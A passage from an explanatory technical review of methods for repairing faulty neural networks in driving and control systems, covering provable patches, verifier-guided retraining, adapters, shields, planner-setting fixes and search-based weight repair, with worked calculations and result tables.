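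Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists, that it fixes the whole region, and that it doesn't make any correct region incorrect. The last guarantee requires the switch to drop off steeply enough. A steep drop can make the output change very quickly at the region's edge, which may be undesirable in a steering command.

On a simplified, three-input relative of ACAS Xu, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions and broke none of 79 correct ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also repaired all 87, but when it repaired only 20 or 50 of them, it broke 8 per cent of the correct regions.

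Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that had around 3,000. Camera input makes this worse, because a network with many neurons and pixels has a vast number of linear regions, and a patch for one image might not apply to the next frame. For larger networks, Fu and Li attach the patch at a later layer, where inputs with similar features lie close together, but they then lose the guarantee that distant inputs keep their old outputs. They tested this on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights. Repairing its output on 50 images lowered its accuracy from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered it to 68.9 per cent.

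### Training until a verifier finds no fault

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, combine proof with training. Their program computes every output that a ReLU network can produce for a given range of inputs, and identifies the unsafe outputs and the inputs that cause them. It then trains the network to move the corners of the unsafe output set to the nearest safe values, and repeats the analysis. It stops when the analysis finds no unsafe outputs, which proves that the network is safe for that range of inputs. Unlike a weight patch, this repair can change every weight.

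Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 35 break at least one of their safety requirements, and Yang's team repaired all 35. Other researchers count 36 faulty networks because the result for one depends on numerical rounding.

| Repair | Networks | Result | Effect elsewhere | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | One ACAS Xu network | All 10 slices repaired | 0 of 5,466 correct inputs broken | 21 seconds |
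| Fine-tuning, in the same test | The same network | Errors on sampled repair points rose from 3 to 181 | 650 of 5,466 correct inputs broken | Stopped after 78 minutes |
| Fu and Li | One simplified network | All 87 regions repaired | Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8% | 2.5 seconds |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur, as tested by Fu and Li | The same simplified network | All 87 regions repaired | Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.6% | 26 seconds |
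| Yang and colleagues | 35 ACAS Xu networks | All requirements met | Same advice as before on 99.7% of test inputs, on average | 7 seconds to 2 hours each |

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured no damage when they tested their method, but Fu and Li measured a lot when they tested it. The two tests used different networks, edited different layers and checked for damage on different inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur used correct inputs sampled in much the same way as the faulty ones, while Fu and Li measured accuracy over the network's whole training data.

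Exact analysis can be slow, as the two-hour run in the last row shows. Yang's method took about a minute on average for 33 of the networks. The other two had requirements covering much larger ranges of inputs, and took one and two hours. An approximate method called ART repaired those two in about 90 seconds each, but across all 35 networks its repairs preserved only 96.2 per cent of the original advice on average.

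Yang's team also repaired three controllers that land a simulated rocket on a barge. Under the requirements, for example, the thrusters must not tilt the rocket further when it is leaning and still rotating the same way. All 15 repair attempts succeeded, each taking between 5 and 44 minutes. The average reward, a measure of how well the rocket lands, changed by between −16.5 and +8.8 per cent. In the worst case, the repaired controller met both requirements but landed the rocket noticeably less well.

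Many methods use a simpler loop. A verifier finds inputs that break the requirement, the repair program fixes the network's behaviour on them, and the two steps repeat until the verifier finds no more. The network is then proved to meet the requirement, but the loop may never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that it ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation. For whole networks, it can run forever if the range of inputs is unlimited. It is not known whether it always ends when the range is limited, as it normally is in practice. Most verifiers return any violation they find, not necessarily the worst. The proof then fails even for linear models, although the loop always ended in the researchers' experiments.

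### Larger networks

Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent driving models, are harder to repair provably. A 2023 method by Tao and colleagues keeps a network's original architecture, without adding a second copy or a patch, and Nawas and colleagues extended provable repair to transformers that classify images. But according to *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), provable methods for transformers have concentrated on the last layer. In a classifier with two possible answers, that layer has so few weights that the solver soon can't satisfy all the conditions.

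Hsu's team edits the layer before it, a grid of 768 by 768 weights. Their program treats the effect of a small weight change as linear, solves for the best change, updates the weights and repeats. After four to six rounds it stops and checks the result on the real network. The tests used text classifiers and sentences altered slightly to fool them. In one test the method corrected all 108 failing sentences and kept all 800 protected ones correct. On 2,000 other sentences, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 91.4 per cent, so the repair broke at least 6.8 per cent of them. When no sentences were protected, accuracy on other text fell to nearly zero.

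These results are only indirect evidence about driving models. A proof for a planner such as ReCogDrive would also have to account for the randomness in its output.

### From one output to the whole run

Most of these proofs cover a network's output for a given input, not where the vehicle ends up. Suppose a repair guarantees that a car brakes at 1 metre per second squared or harder whenever it is too close to the car in front. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 35 metres behind another moving at a constant 10 metres per second. If it brakes at exactly 1 metre per second squared, the gap would have to shrink by 10² / (2 × 1) = 50 metres before the speeds matched. The car hits the one in front even though it meets the proven requirement at every moment.

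One remedy is to choose a requirement on single outputs that implies safety over time. Majd and colleagues did this for a small wheeled robot whose controller had two hidden layers of ten neurons. They defined a number b that is positive outside an obstacle, zero at its edge and negative inside, and required that

rate of change of b ≥ −γ × b

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the obstacle, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go any further. A function used in this way is known as a control barrier function. The robot's commanded speed affects b linearly, so the requirement is again an inequality that a solver can handle. After a last-layer repair, the robot slowed near the obstacle and steered clear of it in simulation. But the solver imposed the condition only at states sampled from 100 example runs, and no proof covers the states in between.

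In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry account for the vehicle's motion in the repair. Their method corrects a controller at one state that leads to an unsafe position, while guaranteeing that vehicles starting anywhere in a verified safe area remain safe for a set number of steps. It requires exact equations of motion and a network architecture called a two-level lattice. Such a network computes many linear functions of its input, takes the smallest value in each of several groups and outputs the largest of these. Each function has its own weights, so the solver can correct the one responsible for the failure. A second calculation adjusts the others so that the corrected function determines the output at the failing state. Limits on the size of the weights restrict how far the vehicle can travel from the safe area.

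The team repaired a controller for a simulated four-wheeled car in less than nine seconds of computing time, and the car then avoided the forbidden zone. The guarantee for the safe area covers seven steps of 0.01 seconds each. At 0.3 metres per second, the car moves about two centimetres in that time, and the forbidden zone is more than three metres from the safe area, so no steering command could have broken the guarantee. With the published weights, the repaired controller turns the car at almost 10 radians per second (about 570 degrees per second) at the failing state. The equations of motion do not limit how fast the car turns, but a real car could not turn that fast.

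In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) use a different kind of repair, in which the controller keeps adjusting one layer during operation to compensate for weakened actuators, the parts that carry out its commands. Before deployment, they disturb each layer in simulation and select the one where changes most reduce the tracking error, the gap between actual and intended motion. Their proof covers the whole run and shows that this error shrinks until it stays within a fixed bound, provided that suitable weights for that layer exist. Their example is a spacecraft that turns using four reaction wheels.

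All three methods depend on equations of motion for the vehicle. Engineers have such equations for a car's position and speed, but a proof for a camera-based planner would also need a model of how each command changes the next images and how other road users respond. The proof would be only as reliable as that model.

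## Can a fault be fixed while the original weights stay as they are?

Adapters and shields leave the network's original weights unchanged, so developers can undo the repair exactly by removing the adapter or shield. While active, however, either one may change the car's behaviour in any situation, so the rule for when it applies matters a great deal.

### Low-rank adapters

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of weights, W. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds a second grid to W and trains only that one. To keep the number of new weights small, the second grid is the product of two thin matrices, A and B. Liu and colleagues write this for their driving planner as

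new weights = W + (1/r) × A × B

where r, the rank, is the number of columns in A and of rows in B. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, all frozen. With a rank of 16, A and B have 256 × 16 = 4,096 weights each, so the adapter adds 8,192, an eighth of the original number. In return, the correction is less flexible. It can shift the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 256.

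Other adapters work on a planner's inputs or its finished path. The one in *Lao Siji* feeds the route and the car's recent motion into openpilot. The adapter's output layers start at zero, so training begins from exactly the shipped model's behaviour. The team freezes openpilot's image encoder (353 million weights) but keeps training the part that plans the path (16 million), so this repair leaves only some of the original weights unchanged. Lin and colleagues freeze the whole planner. Their adapter takes the scene and the planner's path as input and predicts a correction to add to that path.

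### Specialists for hard cases

Liu's team built a method called R2SE, which trains adapters on the scenes that a planner handles worst. It runs the planner on its training scenes and scores each one:

difficulty = (1 − driving score) + 0.1 × perception error + 0.01 × uncertainty

A scene's difficulty depends on bad driving, perception error and uncertainty, with bad driving counting far more than the other two. The driving score is NAVSIM's, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and is subtracted from 1 to measure bad driving. If a path scores 0.2 and the perception error is half the largest in the data, the difficulty is 0.8 + 0.05, plus a little for uncertainty. The team kept the hardest 1 per cent of about 100,000 scenes. Using only the 500 or so scenes with a driving score of zero worked almost as well, while using the hardest 10 per cent worked slightly worse.

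Six adapters then learn from these scenes, mixed with ordinary ones, through GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Zhang's team used on ReCogDrive. The training also penalises unsafe paths and continues to reward similarity to human driving. The adapters raised the planner's average score on the NAVSIM test scenes from 87.0 to 89.7 out of 100, but only to 87.9 when trained without the human examples.

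While the car drives, R2SE averages the six adapters' outputs and measures how much they disagree. It chooses between the adapted planner (the specialist) and the original one by comparing this disagreement with a curve fitted to the disagreement on the hard training scenes. With this switch, the average rose to 91.6.

The team also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, where R2SE raised a different planner's success rate across 220 scenarios from 67.3 to 69.5 per cent, a net gain of about five scenarios. Success in emergency braking rose from 83.3 to 90.0 per cent, but success in merging fell from 58.8 to 53.3 per cent.

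Liu's team also compared R2SE with three other ways of refining the planner, and counted a test case as forgotten if its score fell at all. This is broader than a regression, because the car may still have handled the case. The team reports 41 per cent less forgetting and 48.7 per cent better handling of hard cases. Both figures compare R2SE with full tuning by reinforcement learning, not with the original planner, and neither is in percentage points. If full tuning made 20 cases in 100 worse, R2SE would make about 12 worse. Full tuning is also a weak baseline, because it made the car so cautious that its progress score fell to 80.9, below the original planner's 81.8.

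The other two methods did better than full tuning. Elastic weight consolidation retrains the existing weights but penalises changes to those that matter most for earlier abilities. It averaged 88.6 and left more hard cases unsolved than any other method. The paper also reports that it handled hard cases 19.5 per cent better than R2SE, which is difficult to reconcile with that result. A dynamic network, which gives new situations their own weights, improved performance on hard cases more than any other method. But its average was 2.5 points below R2SE's, and it reduced forgetting by only 31.1 per cent, apparently also relative to full tuning. R2SE's advantage is therefore that it balances improvement on hard cases with retention of earlier abilities.

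### Frozen weights do not prevent forgetting

An ordinary adapter acts on every input, so a network can lose abilities even though its original weights are intact. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in vision-language models trained on driving data. They collected 1,000 images of rare road scenes, asked each model to name the important objects, and had a language model grade the answers. The retention rate is the score after training divided by the score before it.

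The table gives their results for one model with about three billion weights. The question score covers traffic situations and driving decisions.

| Training | Retention rate | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28.7 |
| All weights | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| One low-rank adapter | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Several adapters with routing | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| Routing plus learned prompts | 79.0% | 41.0 |

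Training the single adapter caused as much forgetting as full training did and left the model worse at traffic questions than before. Mao's team tried the same approach on five other models, and retention ranged from 43 to 71 per cent. They conclude that a simple adapter isn't enough for rare scenes.

One alternative trains several adapters as experts on different driving conditions. A small gating network combines them based on cues such as visibility and traffic density. A second component selects learned prompts that suit the question and places them before it. Even this version lost a fifth of the original model's ability to detect rare objects.

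Tang, Cui and colleagues at Nvidia found a similar pattern in *CoLT-Drive* (2026). They inserted unusual objects into pictures of ordinary driving scenes and asked a model with about two billion weights what the car should do. The car may be able to drive carefully past a plastic bag, for example, but not past a fallen tree. The original model chose an acceptable action 50.3 per cent of the time. Training one adapter on ordinary driving data cut this to 32.4 per cent, probably because the model had specialised in common situations. Tang's team then blended the weights of the original and trained models, froze the result and added routed adapters, which raised the figure to 60.8 per cent. However, the blending changes the original weights.

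Neither team had its models drive, so the results cover only what the models detect and recommend. These results don't contradict Liu's, which come from adapters in a planner with its own switch.

### A patch that runs only when needed

*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) repairs image classifiers that make errors on pictures degraded by effects such as fog, snow or blur, while leaving most inputs unaffected. It attaches a small probe to each stage of the frozen network to estimate which stage contributes most to an error. A gate learns to predict from the network's internal signals whether a picture will cause an error. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a small patch network processes the suspect stage's input and adds its result to that stage's output. An automated search chooses the patch's design using unlabelled pictures from the place where the network will operate.

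The team tested the patches on images that the four original classifiers had got wrong. Averaged over 15 types of image corruption, the patches corrected between 23 and 37 per cent of these images, depending on the classifier. The best competing method, which retrained the whole network, corrected between 21 and 32 per cent. The gate, probes and patch together increased the number of weights by between 8 and 23 per cent.

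### Shields

A shield works outside the network and needs no access to its weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One limits the network to a list of safe actions, and the other replaces any unsafe action the network chooses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup controller. Besides the monitor, this requires a backup that can drive the car and a clear condition for switching to it.

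Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a shield to TransFuser v6, a planner that uses cameras, lidar and radar. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule turns the scene into a limit on the command, and the shield then picks the permitted command closest to what the network wanted. For a red light, the calculation is

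safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

limit on the command = (safe speed − current speed) / c

where c is a constant and the command runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). Suppose that the stop line is 22.5 metres away, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and c is 10. The safe speed is √225 = 15 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 18, the limit is −0.3. A network that asks for a throttle of 0.4 gets gentle braking at −0.3 instead, while one that is already braking at −0.5 keeps its own command. When several rules apply, the strictest limit wins.

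On unfamiliar scenes from the Fail2Drive benchmark, the success rate with the shield was 81.3 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the planner alone in the benchmark's public results. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent. In one scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, but the radar detected a solid object and the shield braked. The main drawback was delay, as the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent and more runs timed out. On familiar scenes, success fell by one percentage point.

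This shield can only restrict what the planner proposes. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the shield had no safe alternative path, so it stopped the car. It also takes most of its information about the scene from the network it supervises. If that network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule is not triggered.

A shield also leaves the fault in the network, so it has to intervene every time the fault recurs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* compares shielding with repair on small simulated systems with obstacles, using 200 runs per configuration. The shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times. In the hardest configurations of two of these systems, it succeeded in 97 and 99 per cent of runs, while a one-time repair for each new obstacle succeeded in every run.

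### Changing the planner's settings

Other repairs change how the car plans, so that it avoids getting into the dangerous situation. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo has a separate planning module with named settings, such as the distance it keeps from the car in front.

FixDrive starts from a recording of a failed run and calculates the robustness score at each moment. It identifies the moment when the car breaks a rule and an earlier near miss, when the score first drops below a chosen threshold. It then gives OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a picture of both moments, the broken rule and Apollo's current settings. GPT-4 Turbo returns a short program in a language made for driving rules. One such program sets the cruising speed to 30 kilometres per hour inside a junction if the light is green and there is an obstacle within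 20 metres. The language model runs only offline, so its delays do not affect the moving car.

The team tried this on eight scenarios in which Apollo usually or always failed, and generated 20 suggestions for each. The share that worked ranged from 15 to 100 per cent and averaged about half. Every scenario had at least one suggestion that made all the repeated runs succeed. REDriver, an earlier program that corrects the planned path as the car drives, made all the runs succeed in only two scenarios. In one collision, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would not cross its path. REDriver relied on the same prediction and could not reverse the decision not to yield.

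The advertised cost of $0.08 per violation covers only one suggestion. Where only 15 per cent of suggestions work, developers need about seven attempts on average, or roughly 50 cents, plus up to 12 minutes of computing to analyse the recording. Simulations to test the suggestions cost extra. The team tried seven values for the near-miss threshold, and only one led to repairs for all eight scenarios. They chose that value using the same eight scenarios.

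Sun's team then applied all 22 resulting programs to 269 of Apollo's standard scenarios. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, including every journey that Apollo had completed before, and accidents fell from nine to eight. But the method needs adjustable settings, and an end-to-end network has no setting for following distance.

### When the switch is wrong

A gate, a routing network and the trigger of a driving rule all decide when a repair applies, and each can make two mistakes. It can miss a failure, or it can activate the repair in a situation that the original network would have handled. The repair rate therefore depends on both the switch and the patch, and so does the negative flip rate:

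change in the share of cases handled = (F × c × f) − ((1 − F) × t × b)

F is the share of cases that fail before the repair, c is the share of those failures that the switch catches, and f is the share of caught failures that the patch fixes. Of the cases that the network already handled correctly, t is the share that trigger the patch, and b is the share of those triggering cases that the patch breaks.

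Suppose a network fails in 1 per cent of cases. The switch catches 90 per cent of these failures, and the patch fixes 60 per cent of those caught, a gain of 0.54 percentage points. If 5 per cent of the cases the network handled correctly also trigger the patch, and the patch breaks a tenth of those, the loss is 0.495 points, which almost cancels the gain. If the network originally failed in only 0.1 per cent of cases, the same repair makes it worse by about 0.45 points.

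A false-trigger rate of 5 per cent is realistic. The gate in Fang's experiments separated failing pictures from others well by the usual standards but, judging by the published training counts, it still fired on about 3 to 5.5 per cent of ordinary training pictures. Fang's team included these pictures in the patch's training data so that the patch would learn not to change correct answers.

R2SE shows how much the design of the switch matters. Liu's team kept the same adapters and tried several ways of judging whether disagreement among them was unusual.

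| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original planner only | 87.0 |
| Adapters always on | 89.7 |
| Switch using a generalised Pareto curve | 91.6 |
| Switch using a kernel density estimate | 89.6 |
| Switch using a simple percentile | 87.9 |

The generalised Pareto curve is designed for extreme values. Using a simple percentile lost most of the adapters' gains. Disagreement among the adapters is also an imperfect warning, because all six learned from the same scenes and can make the same mistake.

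The paper gives contradictory rules for when to switch to the original planner. In the text, the original planner takes over when the adapters are unusually uncertain, but in the formula and the step-by-step procedure, it takes over when they are unusually certain. Anyone rebuilding the method would have to find out which rule is right, because the wrong one would turn the adapters on in scenes that the original planner should handle.

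In a moving car, the system can also switch rapidly back and forth between planners. If one planner calls for swerving and the other for braking, this could result in a path that neither would have produced alone. Patiño Idarraga's team guard against a related problem by having their shield keep a confirmed obstacle in memory for a short time after it disappears from view.

### Why patches pile up

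Each new kind of failure may need another adapter, gate or rule. In Liu's example layer, six adapters have 49,152 weights, and eight would have as many as the frozen layer. REASSURE, the patching method with guarantees, grows even faster because it adds a patch for every faulty region. Developers can merge an adapter into the original weights to save space, but then they can no longer simply remove it.

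False triggers add up too. If each of 22 patches wrongly fires in 1 per cent of cases, independently of the others, at least one will wrongly fire in about 20 per cent of cases. Patches can also interfere with one another, and 22 patches form 231 pairs, each of which might need its own tests.

Liu's team refined their planner in five rounds, and its average score rose each time. But they made the five batches by splitting one dataset at random, so the later rounds did not introduce new kinds of failure the way years of driving would. Adapters also depend on the network they were trained with. When developers replace that network with a newer version, they have to check whether each old fault is still there and retrain or discard the adapter that fixed it.

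## How does search-based repair find better weights?

Search-based repair adjusts a few suspect weights by trial and error. Unlike the solvers behind provable repair, it needs no equations for the network or the vehicle, only a way to run the tests. But it doesn't prove that the repair is correct, and it may need a huge number of tests.

### Finding the suspect weights

Even a small network has too many weights to search at once, so developers start with fault localisation, which ranks weights by how likely they are to have caused a failure. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a widely copied method for repairing image classifiers.

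Arachne gives two scores to each weight in the last layer only, both based on images that the network gets wrong. The first is the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when the weight changes slightly. The second is the weight's contribution to the output, which is the weight multiplied by its input from the previous layer.

The program shortlists the 20 weights with the largest gradients for each failing image, then drops every weight that another one beats on both gradient and contribution. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.2, B has 0.5 and 0.6, and C has 0.4 and 0.5. B beats C on both scores, so the program drops C. It keeps A and B because neither beats the other on both scores.

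Sohn's team tested the ranking on deliberately undertrained classifiers. On a traffic-sign classifier, Arachne corrected a single failing image in 63 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 33 per cent of runs when it chose weights by gradient alone, and in none when it chose them at random.

However, the ranking depends heavily on which failures Arachne is given. In one experiment, the team ran Arachne 30 times, each time on a sample of five pictures of cats that a classifier had labelled as dogs. Each run selected about five weights, and the 30 runs together selected 86 different ones. Random selection would have given about 160, so the ranking does favour certain weights.

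It also ignores the images that the network gets right. A weight that contributes to a failure may matter just as much to correct answers, so changing it can cause regressions. For driving controllers, computing the gradient is also a problem because it requires knowing the correct output, and a single control decision has none.

### Differential evolution, step by step

The first version of Arachne searched for new weights with particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves towards the best values that it and the whole group have found. In the revised version, *Arachne* (2019), Sohn's team switched to differential evolution, which later researchers also used for controllers.

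A candidate in differential evolution is a list of values, one for each suspect weight. The program starts with a population of such lists. To create a new one, it takes an existing candidate and adds a fraction of the difference between two others:

new candidate = a + F × (b − c)

Suppose there are two suspect weights and F is 0.5. If a is (0.4, −1.0), b is (0.6, −0.8) and c is (0.2, −1.4), the difference b − c is (0.4, 0.6) and the new candidate is (0.6, −0.7). The program usually mixes some of these values with those of a current member of the population. It then puts the result into the network, runs the tests and calculates a fitness, such as the share of tests passed. If the result is at least as fit as the current member, it replaces that member.

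One round of this for the whole population is called a generation. Early on, the candidates differ widely, so the steps are large. As the candidates gather around good values, their differences shrink and so do the steps. The search can also settle on values that are better than those nearby but not the best overall.

Arachne's fitness function rewards candidate weights for correcting misclassified images and for how many of 200 correctly classified images they keep correct. When Sohn's team used it to reduce how often a classifier mistook cats for dogs, that error fell by 27.5 per cent on the training images and 21.3 per cent on new ones, but the classifier mistook more dogs for cats.

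### Choosing weights with fewer side effects

*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's training history to avoid such side effects. The program compares the finished network with a copy saved one training round earlier. It looks for weights that changed a lot in that round and strongly affect the network's output on images it used to get right and now gets wrong. It leaves out weights that strongly affect the output on images where the network improved.

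The team tested NeuRecover and its own reimplementation of Arachne on 18 combinations of network, training length and image set. Arachne made the networks misclassify up to 40 per cent of the images they had previously got right, compared with at most 10 per cent for NeuRecover. But NeuRecover raised overall accuracy in only seven of the 18 tests, and Arachne in one. Retraining with the failing images raised accuracy in all nine cases for which the team gives figures.

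Search is easier to justify when engineers want to fix one error and leave everything else alone. The table shows results for one network that confused cats with dogs.

| Method | Targeted errors fixed | Correct images broken | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 points |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 points |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 points |

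Retraining gave the best accuracy but also caused the most new image failures, spread over many categories. Tokui and colleagues argue that this is a problem in safety work, because engineers have to investigate every new failure even when the total falls. NeuRecover avoids most of that work because it fixes very little. It also relies on failures that an earlier version of the network handled correctly, so it can do little for a situation that the network never learned.

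For a car, overlooking a pedestrian is a worse error than confusing two kinds of lorry. In *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues report that existing methods do poorly at fixing several kinds of error at once. Their method, DistrRep, searches for the best repair for each critical error separately, then merges the repairs into one network, taking into account risk levels set by partners in the car industry. On three classifiers of driving images, it did better than retraining and than repair methods that ignore risk.

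A more recent method, SHARPEN, ranks whole neurons by their Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average difference the player makes to a team's result, over every order in which the team could assemble. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast approximation because an exact calculation would take far too long for a large network. SHARPEN ranks the layers first, then the neurons within the most suspicious layers. CMA-ES then searches for better weights, learning from good candidates which weights should change together.

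One of their tests used an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give an attacker's chosen answer. Repairing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack's success by 99 per cent and the classifier's accuracy by 0.6 per cent. Repairing random neurons reduced the attack's success by only 0.5 per cent. Random neurons did much better in a small network that predicts people's incomes, where repairing them reduced unfairness by 36 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the top-ranked ones.

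Ordinary driving faults may be harder to locate than a planted backdoor. To find the backdoor, SHARPEN compared the damaged network with a clean copy from before the attack. Developers of a driving model would have a similar clean copy only if an update had introduced the fault. Sun and colleagues did not test driving controllers, and they say the computation needed to estimate Shapley values is an obstacle for very large models.

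### Judging candidates by whole runs

Lyu and colleagues applied differential evolution to controllers in a method called ContrRep. A candidate's fitness is the share of 100 simulated runs that meet the requirement.

Besides the two cruise controllers, the team repaired two networks that control the fuel supply in an engine model developed by Toyota. These networks have 450 and 675 weights and must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20 per cent of its target for 30 seconds. All four controllers passed all 100 tests until the team overwrote ten weights in each.

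ContrRep needs a list of suspect weights, and the team wrote three lists by hand instead of running a localisation program. One list contained only the ten damaged weights. Of the other two, one added two healthy weights and the other added four, to imitate the errors of a localisation program. The search could set each suspect weight to any value between half and double its current one. The table gives averages over ten searches. Its last column shows the lowest and highest share of previously passing tests that the repair broke, across the three lists.

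| Controller | Pass rate before repair | After, 10 suspects | After, 12 suspects | After, 14 suspects | Passing tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% | 0–0.7% |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Fuel control, 450 weights | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% | 2.3–7.7% |
| Fuel control, 675 weights | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% | 15.9–36.0% |

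The repair greatly improved cruise control, with almost no regressions. Fuel control is harder to repair because the engine's behaviour is more complex. In the worst case, the repair fixed about 24 tests and broke about 13. Those counts imply a pass rate of about 46 per cent, not the published 59.6. The fitness function allows a repair to break some tests while fixing others. Lyu's team leaves a stricter version for future work, while Lu and colleagues use a simulated annealing search designed to protect existing behaviour.

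Adding healthy weights to the list made the repair worse for two controllers, as expected, but better for the other two. The repair probably improved because ContrRep uses five candidates for every suspect weight, so a longer list also means a larger population and a more thorough search.

On average, no setting restored the original 100 per cent. The limits on the search may partly explain this. Half or double a positive number is still positive, so if the random damage had flipped a weight's sign, the search could not flip it back and had to find other values that made up for the damage.

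### A quarter of a million simulated runs

With ten suspects, the population has 50 candidates. Over 50 generations, with 100 tests for each candidate, one repair takes

50 × 50 × 100 = 250,000 simulated runs

Each cruise-control run covers 50 seconds of driving, so these runs add up to about 145 days of driving. With 14 suspects, the number of runs rises to 350,000. This many runs are feasible only because the models are simple and run quickly.

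Lyu's team also tried a shortcut in which the program sorts the failing tests by robustness score, starting with those closest to passing. As soon as a candidate fails to fix one test, the program counts the rest as failures without running them. If the scores are −1, −3 and −8 and a candidate fixes the first test but not the second, the program doesn't run the third.

The program treats the passing tests similarly, starting with those closest to failing. As soon as one still passes, it counts all the safer ones as passing too.

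The shortcut cut the number of runs to between 16 and 57 per cent of the full number, depending on the controller and the list. Most repairs became somewhat worse and a few much worse, so one fragile test that still passes is evidently weak evidence that the others do. For the larger fuel controller with ten suspects, the pass rate after repair fell from 72.9 to 50.7 per cent. For the smaller one with 14 suspects, the share of previously passing tests that the repair broke rose from 2.3 to 20.4 per cent.

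The shortcut helped in one case, the larger cruise controller, which reached 83.3 per cent with ten suspects, compared with 80.5 per cent for the full search. The full search found candidates that fixed some of the hardest tests but not the easy ones, and then got stuck. The shortcut gives such candidates a low fitness, which steers the search towards fixing the easy tests first.

### Could it work on a large planner?

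The ContrRep experiment set an easier task than a real repair. The researchers inserted the faults themselves, and every list of suspect weights included all ten damaged ones. A real ranking might miss some of them, and a real fault might not be confined to a few weights. The team also scored the repaired controllers on the same 100 tests that guided the search, so the results don't show how the controllers would handle other traffic. *AUTOREPAIR* showed that a repaired cruise controller can do much worse on new runs.

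Size is the other obstacle. If a test in a realistic driving simulator takes two minutes, 250,000 tests take 347 days on one machine, or three and a half days on 100 machines, which a large company could afford. But the number of tests grows with the number of suspect weights. Ten weights are 2.2 per cent of a network with 450. The same share of the 16 million weights in openpilot's path planner would be about 356,000. With five candidates for each, the search would need almost nine billion tests, or roughly 34,000 years on one machine.

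Search is practical for a large planner only if localisation can narrow the candidates to a few dozen weights and changing so few is enough to correct the fault. No experiment described here has tested either condition on a large driving model. Planners whose output varies between attempts would also need several runs of each test, and 100 tests would cover very little of what such a planner does.

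A search could also need fewer simulation runs if it chose better candidates. In the tractor experiment, Oksanen allowed each language model only 25 simulated evaluations and gave the same budget to an evolution strategy, a relative of differential evolution. Starting from a network whose weights were all zero, both language models produced a working controller, but the evolution strategy did not. Training by gradient descent produced more accurate steering but used far more simulation. The evidence is limited because each model had only one session per starting network and Oksanen also used the repair sessions to develop the prompt.

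It is unclear how far this approach extends beyond tiny networks. Oksanen cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had GPT-6 Astra repair a car-driving network in a physics game. The model changed 3.5 per cent of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply. The researchers say that editing could remove something that blocked an ability but could not add a missing ability. Another team found that GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with networks of 3,457 weights.

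### Searching through readable rules

Search needs far fewer tests when it changes a program that engineers wrote. In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) repaired two such programs from an industrial partner. Each driving system had four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These could issue conflicting commands, so a list of 204 rules determined at every moment which feature's command the car followed.

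In one failure, the car reached a speed-limit sign while following a faster car. Cruise control commanded it to keep up, and sign recognition commanded it to slow down. The rule for cruise control came first, so the car did not slow down. The repair program, ARIEL, swapped the order of the two rules and changed the distance from the sign at which the car starts to respond.

ARIEL also begins with fault localisation. Ordinary debugging tools compare how often each line of code runs in failing and in passing tests. This hardly helps here, because each driving test consults the rules 1,200 times and most tests use many of the same rules. ARIEL therefore concentrates on the rules in use at the moment of failure and gives severe failures more weight:

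suspicion = (severity of the failures in which the rule was in use at that moment / severity of all failures) / (share of passing tests that used the rule + share of failing tests that used it)

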